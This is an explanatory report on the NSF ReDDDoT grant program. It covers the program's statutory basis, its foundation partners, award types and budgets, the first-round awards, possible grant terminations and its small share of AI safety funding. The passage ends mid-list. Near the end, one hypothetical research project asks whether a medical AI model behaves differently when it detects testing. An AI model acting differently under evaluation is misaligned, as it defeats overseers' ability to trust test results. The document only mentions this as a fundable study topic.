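# The NSF ReDDDoT program: award types, priority technologies and eligibility

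## What ReDDDoT is and how its grants are decided

ReDDDoT, short for Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies, is a grant program of the US National Science Foundation (NSF). It funds teams from different disciplines and sectors, such as computer scientists working with lawyers and a community group, to work out how ethical, legal and social questions can shape a technology while its makers can still change it. NSF launched the program in January 2024 in partnership with five private philanthropies. It has invited proposals twice, offering $16 million in 2024 and $12 million in 2025.

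NSF invites proposals through a solicitation, a document that opens one competition and sets its rules. Below, "the 2024 call" refers to the first solicitation, NSF's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* (2024), and "the 2025 call" refers to the second.

### What NSF meant by "responsible"

In its 2024 call, NSF described a way of working in which the people who make a technology build ethical, legal and societal considerations, along with community values, into every stage of its life, from the first idea to everyday use. The call contains no test that a technology passes or fails. NSF reasoned that each stage offers a chance to involve the people with a stake in the product, and that involving them makes harm less likely. It listed eleven values that might guide the work, including safety, privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability, but left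 the list open and did not rank them. A team could therefore protect privacy at some cost to transparency, or the reverse, and still claim to be following NSF's approach.

NSF (2024) told applicants in a list of frequently asked questions that a project could address the design, development or deployment of a technology and did not have to cover all three. Work on technologies already in use was also in scope, as was social science research on how people use them.

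In 2024, NSF set the program five goals: to fill gaps in research and capacity, build "broad and inclusive" communities of interest, train scientists and engineers in responsible methods, speed up the benefits of technology while preventing harms, and empower communities, "including economically disadvantaged and marginalized populations", to take part from the earliest stages. The 2025 call also has five goals, but NSF rewrote them. In the synopsis posted on the University of Utah's *NSF Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* page, the first goal is to accelerate innovation in "use-inspired and translational research", the last is "empowering all Americans", and the word "inclusive" no longer appears. NSF kept the central aim of embedding ethical, legal and societal considerations in technology almost word for word.

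Both calls use the terms "use-inspired research" and "translation", which NSF (2025) defines in the solicitation for a neighbouring program, Translation to Practice. Use-inspired research seeks both fundamental understanding and the answer to a practical problem. Translation turns research results into products, processes or services. Finding out why flood forecasts fail in small rural valleys would be use-inspired research, and using the findings to build a warning service that a county office can run would be translation. The result need not be sold, since NSF also counts open-source projects and technical standards as translation. The term is broader still in ReDDDoT, whose 2024 call also invited work on codes of conduct and degree programs.

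### The legal basis

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized NSF's new Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP). NSF had already set up the directorate, as David Guston recounts in *Making the Most of the "Ethical and Societal Considerations"* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023). Two sections of the act matter for ReDDDoT.

Section 10383 of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* directs NSF's head to make awards through TIP that, among other things, develop "mutually-beneficial" research partnerships among universities, non-profits, labor organizations, businesses, governments and civil society. It also has TIP work with the rest of NSF to study questions including the "social and ethical consequences" of new technologies.

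Section 10398 covers ethics. Danielle Sumy, a program director at NSF, quoted it as the program's background in her slides for a February 2024 webinar, *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)*. The section requires NSF's director to engage experts in the social dimensions of science and to open formal avenues for public input, both "as appropriate". This is meant to make TIP consider ethical, legal and societal issues when it sets priorities, chooses technologies and makes awards, and "throughout all stages of supported projects".

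Neither section orders NSF to create a grant program for responsible technology. Section 10398 covers how TIP operates across everything it funds, and in the 2024 call NSF claimed only that ReDDDoT was "aligned with" it. Erwin Gianchandani, the head of TIP, went further when NSF announced the first awards, saying that Congress had called on TIP "to invest in exactly this approach". The statute supports the more modest wording in the call. NSF could close ReDDDoT without violating section 10398, provided TIP addressed these considerations in other ways. Running ReDDDoT does not fulfill the duty either, because the duty applies to every project TIP supports.

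Guston draws attention to a separate and wider provision, section 10343, which covers NSF as a whole. It gave the agency 24 months to revise its instructions so that proposals deal with ethical and societal considerations, where they apply, before NSF makes an award. He thought the change historic, though he also saw precedents, such as the two centers for nanotechnology in society that NSF began funding around 2005. (He directed one of them, so he is hardly a neutral witness to their value.)

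TIP's place inside NSF explains why it led a program of this kind. Most of NSF's directorates each look after a family of disciplines. Sumy presented TIP as a "horizontal" that runs across all seven of them and helps their research reach practical use. Five of the seven joined TIP in issuing the 2024 call:

- Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences
- Biological Sciences
- Computer and Information Science and Engineering
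- Geosciences
- STEM Education

The directorates for engineering and for the mathematical and physical sciences did not, although the call lists their federal funding codes. Eight NSF staff members were responsible for the program, two each from TIP and the social sciences directorate and one from each of the others. That mix may change if Congress accepts the budget request for fiscal year 2027, which proposed to cut TIP by 43% and close the social sciences directorate, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

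### The foundations' money and their say

The philanthropic partners in 2024 were Pivotal Ventures, Siegel Family Endowment, the Ford Foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. NSF wrote in the 2024 call that these partners had committed to "annual contributions" toward the grants, but it didn't give an amount.

The five partners had already been working together through a pooled fund, the Public Interest Technology Infrastructure Fund. (Public interest technology is the use of technical expertise for the public good, and the 2024 call invited work on it by name.) *Siegel Announces Partnership with New National Science Foundation Program*, published by Siegel Family Endowment, one of the five, reports that the fund made a $4 million grant "to secure $16 million of funding across a range of NSF Directorates". I think the $16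 million more likely includes the $4 million, which would make the foundations' share about a quarter. NSF's launch announcement presented the $16 million as a joint figure from NSF and its partners, and the 2024 call gives the same number as total funding. Read literally, though, Siegel's wording means the $4 million was in addition to $16 million of federal money.

It is harder to tell how much of the $4 million each of the five contributed. The Ford Foundation lists a $2,103,000 grant to the pooled fund, approved in April 2024, but describes its purpose as strengthening public interest technology in general and does not mention ReDDDoT.

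In return, the foundations could see proposals and, NSF told applicants, "provide their perspectives during the selection process". NSF reserved the right to show them relevant information about the proposals under consideration and the reviews or panel summaries with reviewers' names removed. The foundations took no part in the merit review, and NSF wrote that they did not intend to observe the panels. NSF made the final decisions, and it issues and manages every grant.

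The foundations had no vote, but they could comment on proposals after the experts had written their reviews and before NSF had chosen. The rules don't show how much those comments counted in practice. NSF's answers explaining this are dated April 11, 2024, three days after the deadline for the program's smaller awards. The 2024 call had mentioned the sharing of proposals but not the comments.

It is unclear whether the partnership outlived the first round. When NSF announced the first awards, it named only Ford, McGovern and Siegel, but it introduced them with "including", so the other two foundations may still have been involved. The synopsis of the 2024 call named all five foundations, while the 2025 synopsis, as posted by the University of Utah, names none. This suggests that the partnership ended or at least that the foundations' role shrank, but the evidence is weak because a synopsis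 leaves out most of a call.

### One proposal from submission to award

Louisiana State University won one of the first grants for a full-scale project, with a plan for a "Climate-Informed Flood Risk Mitigation Sandbox". NSF keeps reviews confidential, but the 2024 call describes the process that any such proposal had to go through.

The university submits the proposal on behalf of its researchers. Proposals for full-scale projects were due by 5 p.m. local time on April 22, 2024, through Research.gov or Grants.gov. NSF did not ask for a letter of intent or a preliminary proposal. A team unsure whether its idea fit the program could email a one-page description beforehand, and NSF aimed to reply within five business days. Applicants could also suggest reviewers and name people they did not want as reviewers.

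If the proposal meets the formal requirements, it goes to a program officer, a scientist, engineer or educator on NSF's staff. The program officer reads it and usually recruits three to ten outside experts without a conflict of interest, who work separately, as a panel, or both. They judge it on the two criteria that NSF applies to every proposal it receives:

- **Intellectual merit** is the potential to advance knowledge.
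- **Broader impacts** is the potential to benefit society and bring about specific outcomes that society wants.

A proposal needs both intellectual merit and broader impacts. Even a brilliant flood model would be weak on broader impacts if no emergency manager could use it, while a useful map that repeats well-known methods would be weak on intellectual merit. For both criteria, reviewers also consider how original the idea is, whether the plan is sound and includes a way to measure success, how well qualified the team is, and whether it has the resources it needs. ReDDDoT adds three questions about the need for the work, how the results will be shared, and who is on the team.

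The definitions of NSF's two standard criteria, which were condensed from four earlier ones in 1997, do not tell reviewers to consider what damage a project's technology might do. This omission matters more for ReDDDoT than for most NSF programs because ReDDDoT is about preventing harm. Guston cites a fair complaint by the philosopher Adam Briggle that "broader impacts" presents every impact as good, though innovation makes losers as well as winners. The extra ReDDDoT questions narrow the gap by covering responsible design, but they do not ask about damage directly either.

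Each reviewer or panel generally writes a narrative and gives a summary rating. The program officer weighs this advice with other "appropriate factors" and recommends to a division director that NSF fund or decline the proposal. One such factor may be balance, since NSF told applicants that it wanted a diverse portfolio across the technology areas. The foundations could offer their views at this stage, before the decision.

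After the division director approves a proposal, NSF's grants office must review its business, financial and policy aspects before any money is released. Only a grants officer can commit the agency, so a researcher who hires staff because of an encouraging phone call from the program officer does so at their own risk. Applicants, whether funded or not, receive the full text of their reviews, without the reviewers' names, and an explanation of the decision.

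NSF tries to tell applicants the outcome within six months, and it tentatively set October 1, 2024 as the start date for the first projects. It kept to this schedule for the first awards, which *NSF Invests in Ethical Development of Emerging Technologies* (Jamison, 2024) reported on September 24, about five and a half months after the earlier of the two deadlines.

### What a grant commits the team to

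ReDDDoT awards are standard grants, meaning a fixed sum for a fixed period with no promise of further funding. NSF pays the grant even when a foundation contributed to it, so the applicant organization must be able to receive federal funds. NSF prohibits voluntary cost sharing, so a rich university cannot improve its odds against a small non-profit by pledging its own money to the project.

The principal investigator, who leads the project and answers to NSF for it, must send the agency regular reports. On a grant of more than one year, an annual report is due at least 90 days before each budget period ends. Within 120 days of the grant's expiry, the investigator must file a final report and a short public summary of the results, which NSF posts on its website exactly as written. Missing reports delay further funding on the grant and any other proposals that the project's leaders have pending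 at NSF.

Because NSF runs the program in partnership with foundations, grantees in the first round had to credit the partners as well as NSF in their reports and publications, and NSF shares the project reports with the partners. A general federal rule also requires any iron, steel, manufactured products or construction materials used in a project to come from the United States. This has little effect on a workshop on AI ethics, but a team that wants to build and install equipment has to plan for it.

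## Award types, award sizes and what was funded

In its 2024 call, NSF offered four types of award, from a $75,000 workshop to a three-year project worth up to $1.5 million. It grouped the three smaller types as Phase 1 and called the largest Phase 2. Phase 1 was for teams still exploring a problem or finding partners, and Phase 2 was for teams that already had a track record. Applicants did not need a Phase 1 award to apply for Phase 2.

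### The four award types of 2024

Workshop grants paid up to $75,000 over no more than one year. NSF wanted the workshops to raise awareness, identify what a field of technology needed, and build enough trust among participants for them to work together later. A group might draw up a research agenda for a single technology. NSF expected to fund eight to ten workshops and thought their results could help it set the program's priorities.

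Planning grants gave teams up to $300,000 over at most two years to prepare a larger proposal. Teams could spend the money on travel, meetings with stakeholders, data collection, preliminary experiments or pilot studies. NSF expected to make 10 to 12 of these grants, and it expected each team to be ready by the end to submit a Phase 2 proposal to a future ReDDDoT call. A team that also wanted to hold a workshop on the same topic had to include it in the planning grant. To apply, teams had to submit a research proposal with a project description of up to 15 pages.

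A translational research coordination network (TRCN) was a grant for starting a community of practice, a group of people from different disciplines and sectors who work on a common problem and share what they learn. It could not be used to keep an existing network running. NSF offered up to $500,000 over three to four years and expected to fund only two TRCNs. The maximum came to between $125,000 and $167,000 a year, about the same as a planning grant. That would pay for regular meetings and some joint research, but hardly for a large research program.

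Phase 2 projects received between $750,000 and $1.5 million over three years, and NSF expected to fund 8 to 12. NSF wanted teams with practical experience in responsible design and required a plan for how the partners would work together.

The call suggests four kinds of activity: research, implementation, methods and tools, and infrastructure for education and public engagement. NSF uses "implementation" for that one kind of activity, not for Phase 2 as a whole, even though Phase 2 comes after the planning grants in the call. An implementation activity might demonstrate a responsible way of developing one particular technology. A Phase 2 team could do that, but it could also study how communities govern technology or design a degree program.

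### The Phase 2 minimum and the ban on cost sharing

NSF said the $750,000 minimum reflected the least effort it expected from a project that had to combine several disciplines and sectors. Over three years, that comes to $250,000 a year, or about $83,000 a year for each of three institutions sharing it equally, including overheads. A project with a smaller budget would probably have struggled to pay for more than one serious partner.

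Because NSF banned voluntary cost sharing, the whole minimum had to come from the grant. A team could not ask NSF for $500,000 and reach the $750,000 minimum by pledging $250,000 from a company or a university.

In the 2024 call, planning grants were capped at $300,000 and Phase 2 awards started at $750,000. The only award available between those amounts was a TRCN, which had to be used to build a new network. A team with a $500,000 research project therefore had to shrink it, expand it or apply to another program.

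NSF had $16 million available, not enough to fund every award at its maximum size. Even the lowest number of awards it expected of each type would have cost $16.6 million at the maximum. If NSF had made the highest number it expected of each type, with every Phase 1 grant at the maximum, the 12 Phase 2 projects would have averaged less than $890,000 each.

### The award types of 2025

When NSF announced the first awards, it said it anticipated a second call. That call, NSF 25-536, came out in April 2025 and offered three award types. GrantExec's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT) Program*, a third-party listing, gives the size, length and expected number of awards for each type. Its overall figures agree with those in another listing, HigherGov's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies*, which reports $12 million for an expected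 31 grants.

| 2024 type | 2025 type | Amount per project | Length | Expected in 2024 | Expected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Inform (Workshop) | Up to $75,000 | Up to 1 year | 8–10 | 5–7 |
| Planning grant | Explore | Up to $300,000 | Up to 2 years | 10–12 | 14–16 |
| TRCN | None | Up to $500,000 | 3–4 years | 2 | None |
| Phase 2 project | Execute | $750,000–$1.5 million | 3 years | 8–12 | 6–8 |
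| Total | | | | 28–36, from $16 million | 25–31, from $12 million |

The amounts and lengths of the three remaining award types stayed the same, but their purposes changed somewhat. A planning grant prepared a team for a larger proposal. An Explore project identifies, validates or tests a specific approach to responsible technology, and NSF does not mention a larger proposal to follow in its synopsis. An Explore team could therefore finish with a result, such as evidence that a method works. Inform projects can deliver "products" as well as hold meetings. Execute projects are for established teams, as Phase 2 was, but NSF now asked for existing relationships as well as experience. It also asked for work with a "significant and sustainable impact".

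The $12 million in funding was also tight. If NSF had funded all 31 projects and paid the Inform and Explore teams in full, the eight Execute projects would have averaged about $834,000, not far above their minimum.

The listings give the same due date for proposals, July 8, 2025, but differ on when the call opened. The University of Utah gives a window starting on April 3, GrantExec gives April 8 as the publication date, and HigherGov gives April 18. Applicants therefore had about 12 to 14 weeks to put together a team and write a proposal. The two-week difference is small for an established group but could matter to one that still needed a partner outside the university.

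### 44 awards, about 37 projects

NSF announced the results of the first round on September 23, 2024: 44 awards worth more than $18 million in total. It described the recipients as 44 teams, but the number of separate projects is smaller. When several institutions work on one project, NSF can give each of them its own grant, and it labels these grants "collaborative awards". In NSF's list, 11 of the 44 awards belong to just four projects:

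- *AI Summer Institute on Communities*, a planning grant: New York University (2427677) and North Central College (2427678).
- *Enabling Participatory Privacy Protections for AI Training Data*, Phase 2: Georgetown University (2429838), the University of Maryland (2429839), the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center (2429840) and Columbia University (2429841).
- *Inclusive American Language Technologies*, Phase 2: the Mozilla Foundation (2429337) and Indiana University (2429338).
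- *A User-Centered Platform for Digital Content Integrity*, Phase 2: the Rochester Institute of Technology (2429835), Michigan State University (2429836) and the University of Mississippi (2429837).

Counting each of these projects once leaves 37.

| Type | Awards | Projects | Cost if every project received the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops | 9 | 9 | $675,000 |
| Planning grants | 21 | 20 | $6,000,000 |
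| Phase 2 projects | 14 | 8 | $12,000,000 |
| Total | 44 | 37 | $18,675,000 |

The total of about $18.7 million fits NSF's figure of "more than $18 million." If each institution could have received the maximum separately, the round could have totaled up to almost $28 million.

The grants for the digital content project confirm that the limits apply to whole projects. The Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) reports that the three partners won $1.5 million in total, including $1,125,000 for RIT itself. NSF's award record lists $225,000 for Michigan State, which leaves about $150,000 for Mississippi. These two grants are far below the $750,000 minimum, so the minimum must also apply to the project as a whole. The record of a single grant can therefore greatly understate what a Phase 2 project costs.

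Most teams seem to have received close to the maximum. If the 37 projects received at least $18 million in total, they averaged more than 96% of their ceilings. NSF spent at least $2 million more than it planned and did not explain in its announcement where the extra money came from.

The mix of projects also differed from the plan. NSF funded 20 planning projects, though it had expected 10 to 12, and eight Phase 2 projects, the bottom of the expected range. Few teams may have been ready for a full project, or NSF may have preferred to spread the money among newcomers. NSF has not published the number of proposals of each type, which would help distinguish these explanations. Phase 2 still took most of the money, about 64% if every project received its maximum. The larger number of Explore projects in the 2025 call looks like an adjustment to what NSF had funded the first time.

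### The network missing from the list

NSF's list of 44 contains no TRCN, although NSF had planned for two in its call. It seems to have funded at least one. *Threads that Weave AI*, a page by TASCHA, a research group at the University of Washington, describes a TRCN award on how decisions about the design, adoption and governance of AI affect social justice. The award's full title begins "ReDDDoT Phase 1: TRCN:", as the call required. The team planned to hold workshops and conferences, do joint research, draw up a research agenda and publish the results.

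TASCHA gives a start date of January 1, 2024, which cannot be right because NSF did not post the call until January 9. The date may be an error for January 2025, which would also explain why the award is missing from an announcement in September 2024, but this is a guess. The page gives no amount, but the call capped the award at $500,000.

This network brings the first round to at least 38 projects and their combined ceiling to about $19.2 million. The count could be higher if NSF made other awards after its announcement.

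### What became of the 2025 call

There is no known announcement of awards from the 2025 call, and no known third call. Under NSF's six-month target, applicants should have received decisions by early January 2026.

The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that NSF made no awards, because the agency funds about 11,000 proposals a year and cannot issue a press release for each. It may have made a few ReDDDoT grants without announcing them. But almost 17 months have passed since the deadline, about three times as long as the first round took.

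NSF may also have returned some of the proposals. In guidance last updated three weeks after the deadline, NSF (2025) told researchers that it was returning proposals that did not fit its new priorities. It could return a proposal at any point before a final funding decision, even after outside experts had reviewed it. NSF did not mention ReDDDoT in this guidance, and said it was still accepting proposals to all its open calls.

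The teams with planning grants have the most to lose if the program has stopped. NSF expected them to end their grants by preparing a Phase 2 proposal for a later ReDDDoT call. If they began on the tentative start date of October 1, 2024, the 2025 deadline came nine months into grants that could last two years. A team that used the full two years finished in the autumn of 2026, when no ReDDDoT call was open. It could take its plan to another funder, but that funder may not place the same emphasis on mixed teams.

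### Whether NSF ended any of the existing grants

In 2025, NSF began ending large numbers of grants early, saying they did not match its program goals or priorities. It gave diversity, environmental justice and misinformation as examples of affected subjects. Some ReDDDoT projects cover related subjects, but that does not show that NSF ended them.

Under NSF's *Award Administration Disputes and Misconduct*, a termination ends all or part of a grant early, while a suspension withholds the money temporarily, until the recipient corrects a problem or NSF decides to terminate. Anyone checking a grant will not find suspensions in public grant records, as Ross (2026) points out in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*.

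The clearest evidence concerns Michigan State's part of the digital content project, award 2429836. As of August 2026, NSF listed it as active until September 30, 2027, three years after it began. When NSF terminates a grant, it changes the end date to the termination date, and when it restored grants under a court order in 2025, it put the original end date back. So NSF either never terminated the Michigan State grant or later reinstated it, though a suspension remains possible.

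It is less clear whether RIT's part of the same project, award 2429835, is still active. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025), a press report, describes the cancellation of an RIT grant for a tool to detect videos and photos fabricated with AI. That description closely matches the ReDDDoT project, which is building a platform for journalists and analysts who need to check images, audio and video. But it fits DeFake at least as well. DeFake is the older RIT deepfake detection effort that the project grew out of, and it had more than $2 million from NSF and the Knight Foundation. The Michigan State grant is active, but that doesn't show that RIT's is too, because NSF can end one collaborative award without ending its partners' awards.

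Four of the 44 awards went to University of California campuses: workshops at Berkeley, Davis and Los Angeles, and a planning grant at Santa Cruz. On June 23, 2025, a federal court ordered NSF to reinstate the university's researchers' grants that it had terminated by form letter. NSF reinstated 114 awards by the end of that month. The order would have covered any of the four ReDDDoT grants that NSF had terminated this way, but one cannot tell from the total whether there were any.

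Ross also reports that NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley in April 2026, alleging that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The ReDDDoT workshop grant there (2427618) was probably not one of them. Workshop grants lasted at most a year, so it should have ended in 2025 unless it started late or received an extension.

For most of the 44 ReDDDoT awards, it remains unknown whether NSF terminated, suspended or reinstated them. *NSF Summary*, from Grant Witness, a volunteer project that tracks terminated grants, counts 46 terminations in the TIP directorate but does not divide them by program, so the 46 could include many ReDDDoT grants or none.

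Readers can find the details of each award by looking up its number. The Phase 1 numbers in NSF's announcement lie between 2427332 and 2427775, and the Phase 2 numbers between 2429337 and 2429888. Other programs' awards may fall within the same ranges, so readers need the exact numbers. Searching by program name could miss some awards, since NSF lists the Michigan State grant under "Emerging Technology Pilots".

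NSF's list of terminated grants is not enough on its own. It contained 1,752 grants as of May 21, 2025, according to *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* by COSSA, a Washington association that represents the social sciences. By late May 2026, NSF had not updated it for almost a year. Grant Witness combines that list with federal spending data and reports from researchers, and since June 2026 it has also published a history of events for each grant, according to *NSF grant data update* (Scott, 2026). That history should show whether NSF ended a grant and later restored it. The researcher who runs the project is the surest source for information about a suspension.

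## The priority technologies and the work that fitted them

NSF focused ReDDDoT on artificial intelligence, biotechnology, and the prevention or mitigation of disasters. In its answers to applicants, NSF defined all three broadly. AI includes machine learning, autonomy "and related advances". Biotechnology includes medical technology, genomics and synthetic biology (engineering organisms or their parts for new purposes). Disasters can have natural or human causes, so both hurricanes and chemical spills qualify.

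### Three areas out of ten

NSF picked the three from a list that Congress had written. Section 10387 of the CHIPS and Science Act names ten key technologies, which NSF repeated in the 2024 call:

- artificial intelligence
- high-performance computing
- quantum information systems
- robotics and advanced manufacturing
- natural and human-caused disaster prevention or mitigation
- advanced communications and networking
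- biotechnology
- data storage, distributed ledgers (shared databases such as blockchains) and cybersecurity
- advanced energy and industrial efficiency
- advanced materials science

The same section lists five national challenges: national security, manufacturing and industrial productivity, workforce development and skills gaps, climate change and environmental sustainability, and unequal access to education, opportunity or other services.

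NSF did not explain in the call why it chose these three technologies, and it set no quota for any of them.

### Where the boundaries ran

In 2024, planning grants, networks and Phase 2 projects had to focus on at least one priority area, though they could also include other technologies. Workshops could address any of the ten technologies or five challenges. NSF dropped the exception for workshops in 2025. According to the synopsis posted by the University of Utah, all proposals "should focus on one or more" of the three areas.

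A workshop on quantum computing therefore fitted the 2024 call without any link to AI, and NSF funded one at UCLA, *Responsible Quantum Innovation*. In 2025 the organizers would have had to connect the workshop to a priority area, perhaps by asking how quantum computers could speed up drug design. Neither a planning grant in 2024 nor its 2025 equivalent, an Explore project, could be about quantum computing alone. An AI system that warns of floods fitted both calls. It belonged to two priority areas, which NSF said was welcome.

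These rules may have been flexible. NSF wrote that proposals "should" focus on a priority area, but that Phase 2 teams "must" submit a collaboration plan. The titles of two planning grants it funded suggest work on other technologies on the list: advanced materials at the University of Akron and adaptive manufacturing at Texas Tech. Both teams may have tied their work to a priority area in their proposals, though.

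The rules were least clear for climate work. In the 2024 call, NSF included climate change mitigation and environmental sustainability in the disaster area. In its webinar slides that February, NSF accepted climate work only "as it relates to AI, biotech, or disasters", and it gave much the same answer in April. A project to cut emissions from cement plants could pass as disaster mitigation under the call's wording simply because it slows climate change, but under the later wording the team would have been wise to explain the link to disasters or to use AI or biotechnology.

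The 2025 synopsis does not mention climate. Work on floods or wildfires would still have qualified as disaster work, but the cement project would have had a weaker claim to eligibility unless NSF kept the older language in the body of the call.

### Four types of activity

Just as a project could deal with design, development or deployment alone, it could stick to one of the four types of activity in the 2024 call or combine several. The funded examples below are matched to the types by title:

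- Research examines how responsible methods work and what effects they have. NSF suggested studying how communities can go on governing a technology as it changes. Data & Society, a research institute, won a planning grant to assess the environmental impacts of AI with participatory methods.
- Implementation tries out a responsible approach on a particular technology. Louisiana State University's flood software is an example.
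- Methods and tools are things that other developers can use, such as technology audits, codes of conduct or ways to assess fairness. Georgetown University won a planning grant to pilot a framework for measuring the impacts of AI tools in government agencies.
- Infrastructure means the courses, internships and lasting partnerships that support education and public engagement. Michigan State University won a workshop grant to design teaching modules on the ethics of generative AI.

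### The awards by technology

NSF listed the first-round awards by type of grant rather than by technology, but the titles roughly indicate which technologies the projects involved. Counting each set of collaborative awards as one project, 20 of the 37 projects have AI in the title. The table lists a project that combines two areas under both.

| Type | Projects | AI | Biotechnology | Disasters | None of the three |
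|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning grants | 20 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Workshops | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Phase 2 projects | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 37 | 20 | 3 | 4 | 13 |

Each topic's share of the funding differs from its share of the projects. Assuming every project received its maximum award, those with AI in the title got about 45% of the total and the four disaster projects about 26%. Biotechnology got less than 4%, because it had only two planning grants, a share in one workshop and, judging by titles, no Phase 2 project.

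The figure of 20 probably understates the role of AI. The Phase 2 project on inclusive language technologies almost certainly involves it, and so does the platform for checking whether images and recordings are genuine. The count also leaves out the University of Washington's network on AI and social justice. Biotechnology may be undercounted too, since a cancer center is one of the four partners in the project on privacy and AI training data. But a project with AI in its title isn't necessarily mainly about AI. The workshop at the University of California, Davis was about AI in food systems, and an agricultural funder might have classed it as agricultural research.

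The four workshops with no priority area in their titles show what the 2024 exception was for. One was UCLA's, on quantum. The other three covered network infrastructure, Indigenous approaches to computing, and access to education and jobs for people with physical disabilities. Some of the four would have had to change their subject, or at least their framing, to fit the 2025 rules.

### Flood software in Louisiana

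Louisiana State University is building software that lets local officials test flood rules before they adopt them. NSF lists the three-year grant, which runs to September 2027, at $1,499,722, just under the $1.5 million maximum. Decision-makers from five parishes, Louisiana's equivalent of counties, are working with the researchers.

The software deals with floodplain ordinances, the local laws on what people may build where flooding is likely. A parish council might want to know, for instance, how much damage it would prevent by making builders raise new houses another two feet. To answer such questions, the team combines data on flood hazards, economic losses, the vulnerability of buildings and the effects on residents. LSU AgCenter's *LaHouse awarded $1.5 Million NSF Grant* adds that the prototype will predict how different measures might perform under various future climates, and that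 the engineering consultancy CDM Smith is a partner.

The project also shows how climate work could qualify under the disaster priority area. Its abstract begins with floods and says that climate change will make them worse, but the project's product is a tool for reducing flood risk. The project would have fitted the 2025 call equally well.

The researchers were still developing the platform in March 2025, according to LSU's *Fighting Flooding* (2025). The most useful evidence of success would be a parish changing an ordinance because of what the software showed, but no parish is known to have done so.

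Two other Phase 2 projects belong to this area. Iowa State University is working on disaster preparedness for rural electric networks. Rice University's project, *Responsible Multi-Modal AI Systems for Multi-Hazard Resilience and Situational Awareness*, is the real project most similar to the AI flood-warning system described above.

### Biotechnology and biosecurity

The two biotechnology planning grants went to Harvard Medical School and the University of Wisconsin. Harvard's grant was for piloting an "impact accelerator" for equity and ethics in genetics. The term suggests a program that supports innovators while they develop their ideas. Wisconsin's grant was for work on new cellular technologies for preserving ecosystems, including the ethics of using them and data sovereignty, which is the right of a community or nation to control data about itself and its resources.

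Texas A&M University's workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity: Technologies and Policy Options to Leverage Opportunities and Mitigate Risks*, combined biotechnology and AI. Biosecurity is protection against dangerous biological agents, including those released deliberately. AI could help detect outbreaks early, but it could also help an attacker design or produce a pathogen. The title covers both possibilities, and its mention of policy options suggests that the organizers wanted recommendations as well as technical discussion. No findings from the workshop are known.

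### The Berkeley workshop on open-source AI

Berkeley's organizers published the findings of their workshop on what responsible openness in AI would mean. Developers can release some parts of an AI system, such as its code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and keep others private, such as the training data, so people use "open" to mean very different things.

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 75 people registered. Based on the paper's percentages, 41 came from academia, 15 from civil society or non-profits, 11 from industry, seven from government and one from a foundation. NSF funding helped about a third of them travel. The first day consisted of talks and panels. On the second, groups of seven to nine held three sessions in which they imagined the world they wanted in ten years, proposed actions to get there,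 and listed what researchers still needed to find out.

The groups largely agreed that they wanted a future of shared prosperity in which AI serves social justice and people have a democratic say in how it develops. They had more trouble settling on actions to achieve it. One group wrote that openness should be compulsory and also that systems should be "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities." Other proposals included both giving open developers a legal safe harbor and holding developers liable for foreseeable harms.

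Smith and colleagues sort these conflicts into four tensions:

- whether openness is a goal in itself or a means to other goals
- whether it is enough to release more models and data, or people also need help to use them
- whether openness should be mandatory or conditional
- whether openness is sufficient, or its value depends on who builds, governs and uses the systems

The second and fourth overlap a good deal, since both turn on whether openness is enough by itself.

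The Berkeley participants also produced a research agenda, as NSF had suggested for workshops. Its eight headings range from evaluation and safety to funding and public infrastructure. Some of its questions are technical, including which properties, such as privacy or explainability, anyone can realistically guarantee in an open setting.

The evidence that the disagreements run deep is weaker. The organizers chose not to seek consensus because they believed that pressure to agree silences minority views. That is reasonable, but a workshop that never asks people to settle their differences will usually end with those differences intact. The researchers also found the tensions mainly by comparing written proposals that were hard to reconcile, not by recording open arguments. A different format might have produced compromises on some of the disagreements, such as a safe harbor with exceptions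 for foreseeable harm. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that most participants were based in the United States and that their recruitment method may have biased the results.

The paper came out in June 2026, almost a year after the deadline for the second call, so the published version was too late to influence NSF's priorities for that call.

### How far this is AI safety funding

AI safety research, in the narrow sense, aims to keep capable AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. ReDDDoT seems to have funded very little of it. The Texas A&M and Berkeley workshops come closest, and together they received at most $150,000, less than 1% of the first round. None of the 37 titles mentions alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) or interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). The word "safety" appears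 in only one title, that of Akron's project on materials.

In a wider sense, AI safety also covers everyday harms, such as leaks of private data or speech recognition that fails people who stutter. Most of the 20 AI projects could count as safety work in this sense, as could the work on fabricated images. This is closer to how NSF used the word. Safety was only one of eleven unranked values in the 2024 call, and NSF suggested that teams work out in practice what principles such as safety, trust or fairness should mean for a given technology. A team could focus entirely on safety, but the call did not require AI projects to address it.

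NSF also pointed applicants to ten other funding opportunities that might suit them better. One was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, an NSF program for research on the safety of systems that use machine learning. The referral did not bar safety research from ReDDDoT, but it suggests that NSF expected technical safety work to be funded mainly elsewhere. Most of ReDDDoT's $18 million therefore does not belong in a total of US government spending on AI safety, unless the total is explicitly based on the wider definition.

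A technical safety project could still have fitted the program in 2024 with the right team. Suppose computer scientists wanted to find out whether a medical AI model behaves differently when it can detect that someone is testing it. AI was a priority area, so the subject qualified. But reviewers had to consider whether the team and its plans to involve stakeholders suited the program's goals, and a proposal from a single computer science department would have been weak on that point. The researchers would have had a better chance if they had partnered with a patients' group and a hospital that planned to use the model.

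## Who could apply, and what was asked about teams and communities

A patients' group could also have led such a project itself. In the 2024 call, NSF accepted proposals from five kinds of US organization:

- Colleges and universities, including community colleges, with US accreditation and a US campus. A university that wanted to spend grant money at a branch campus abroad had to explain why it could not do the work at home.
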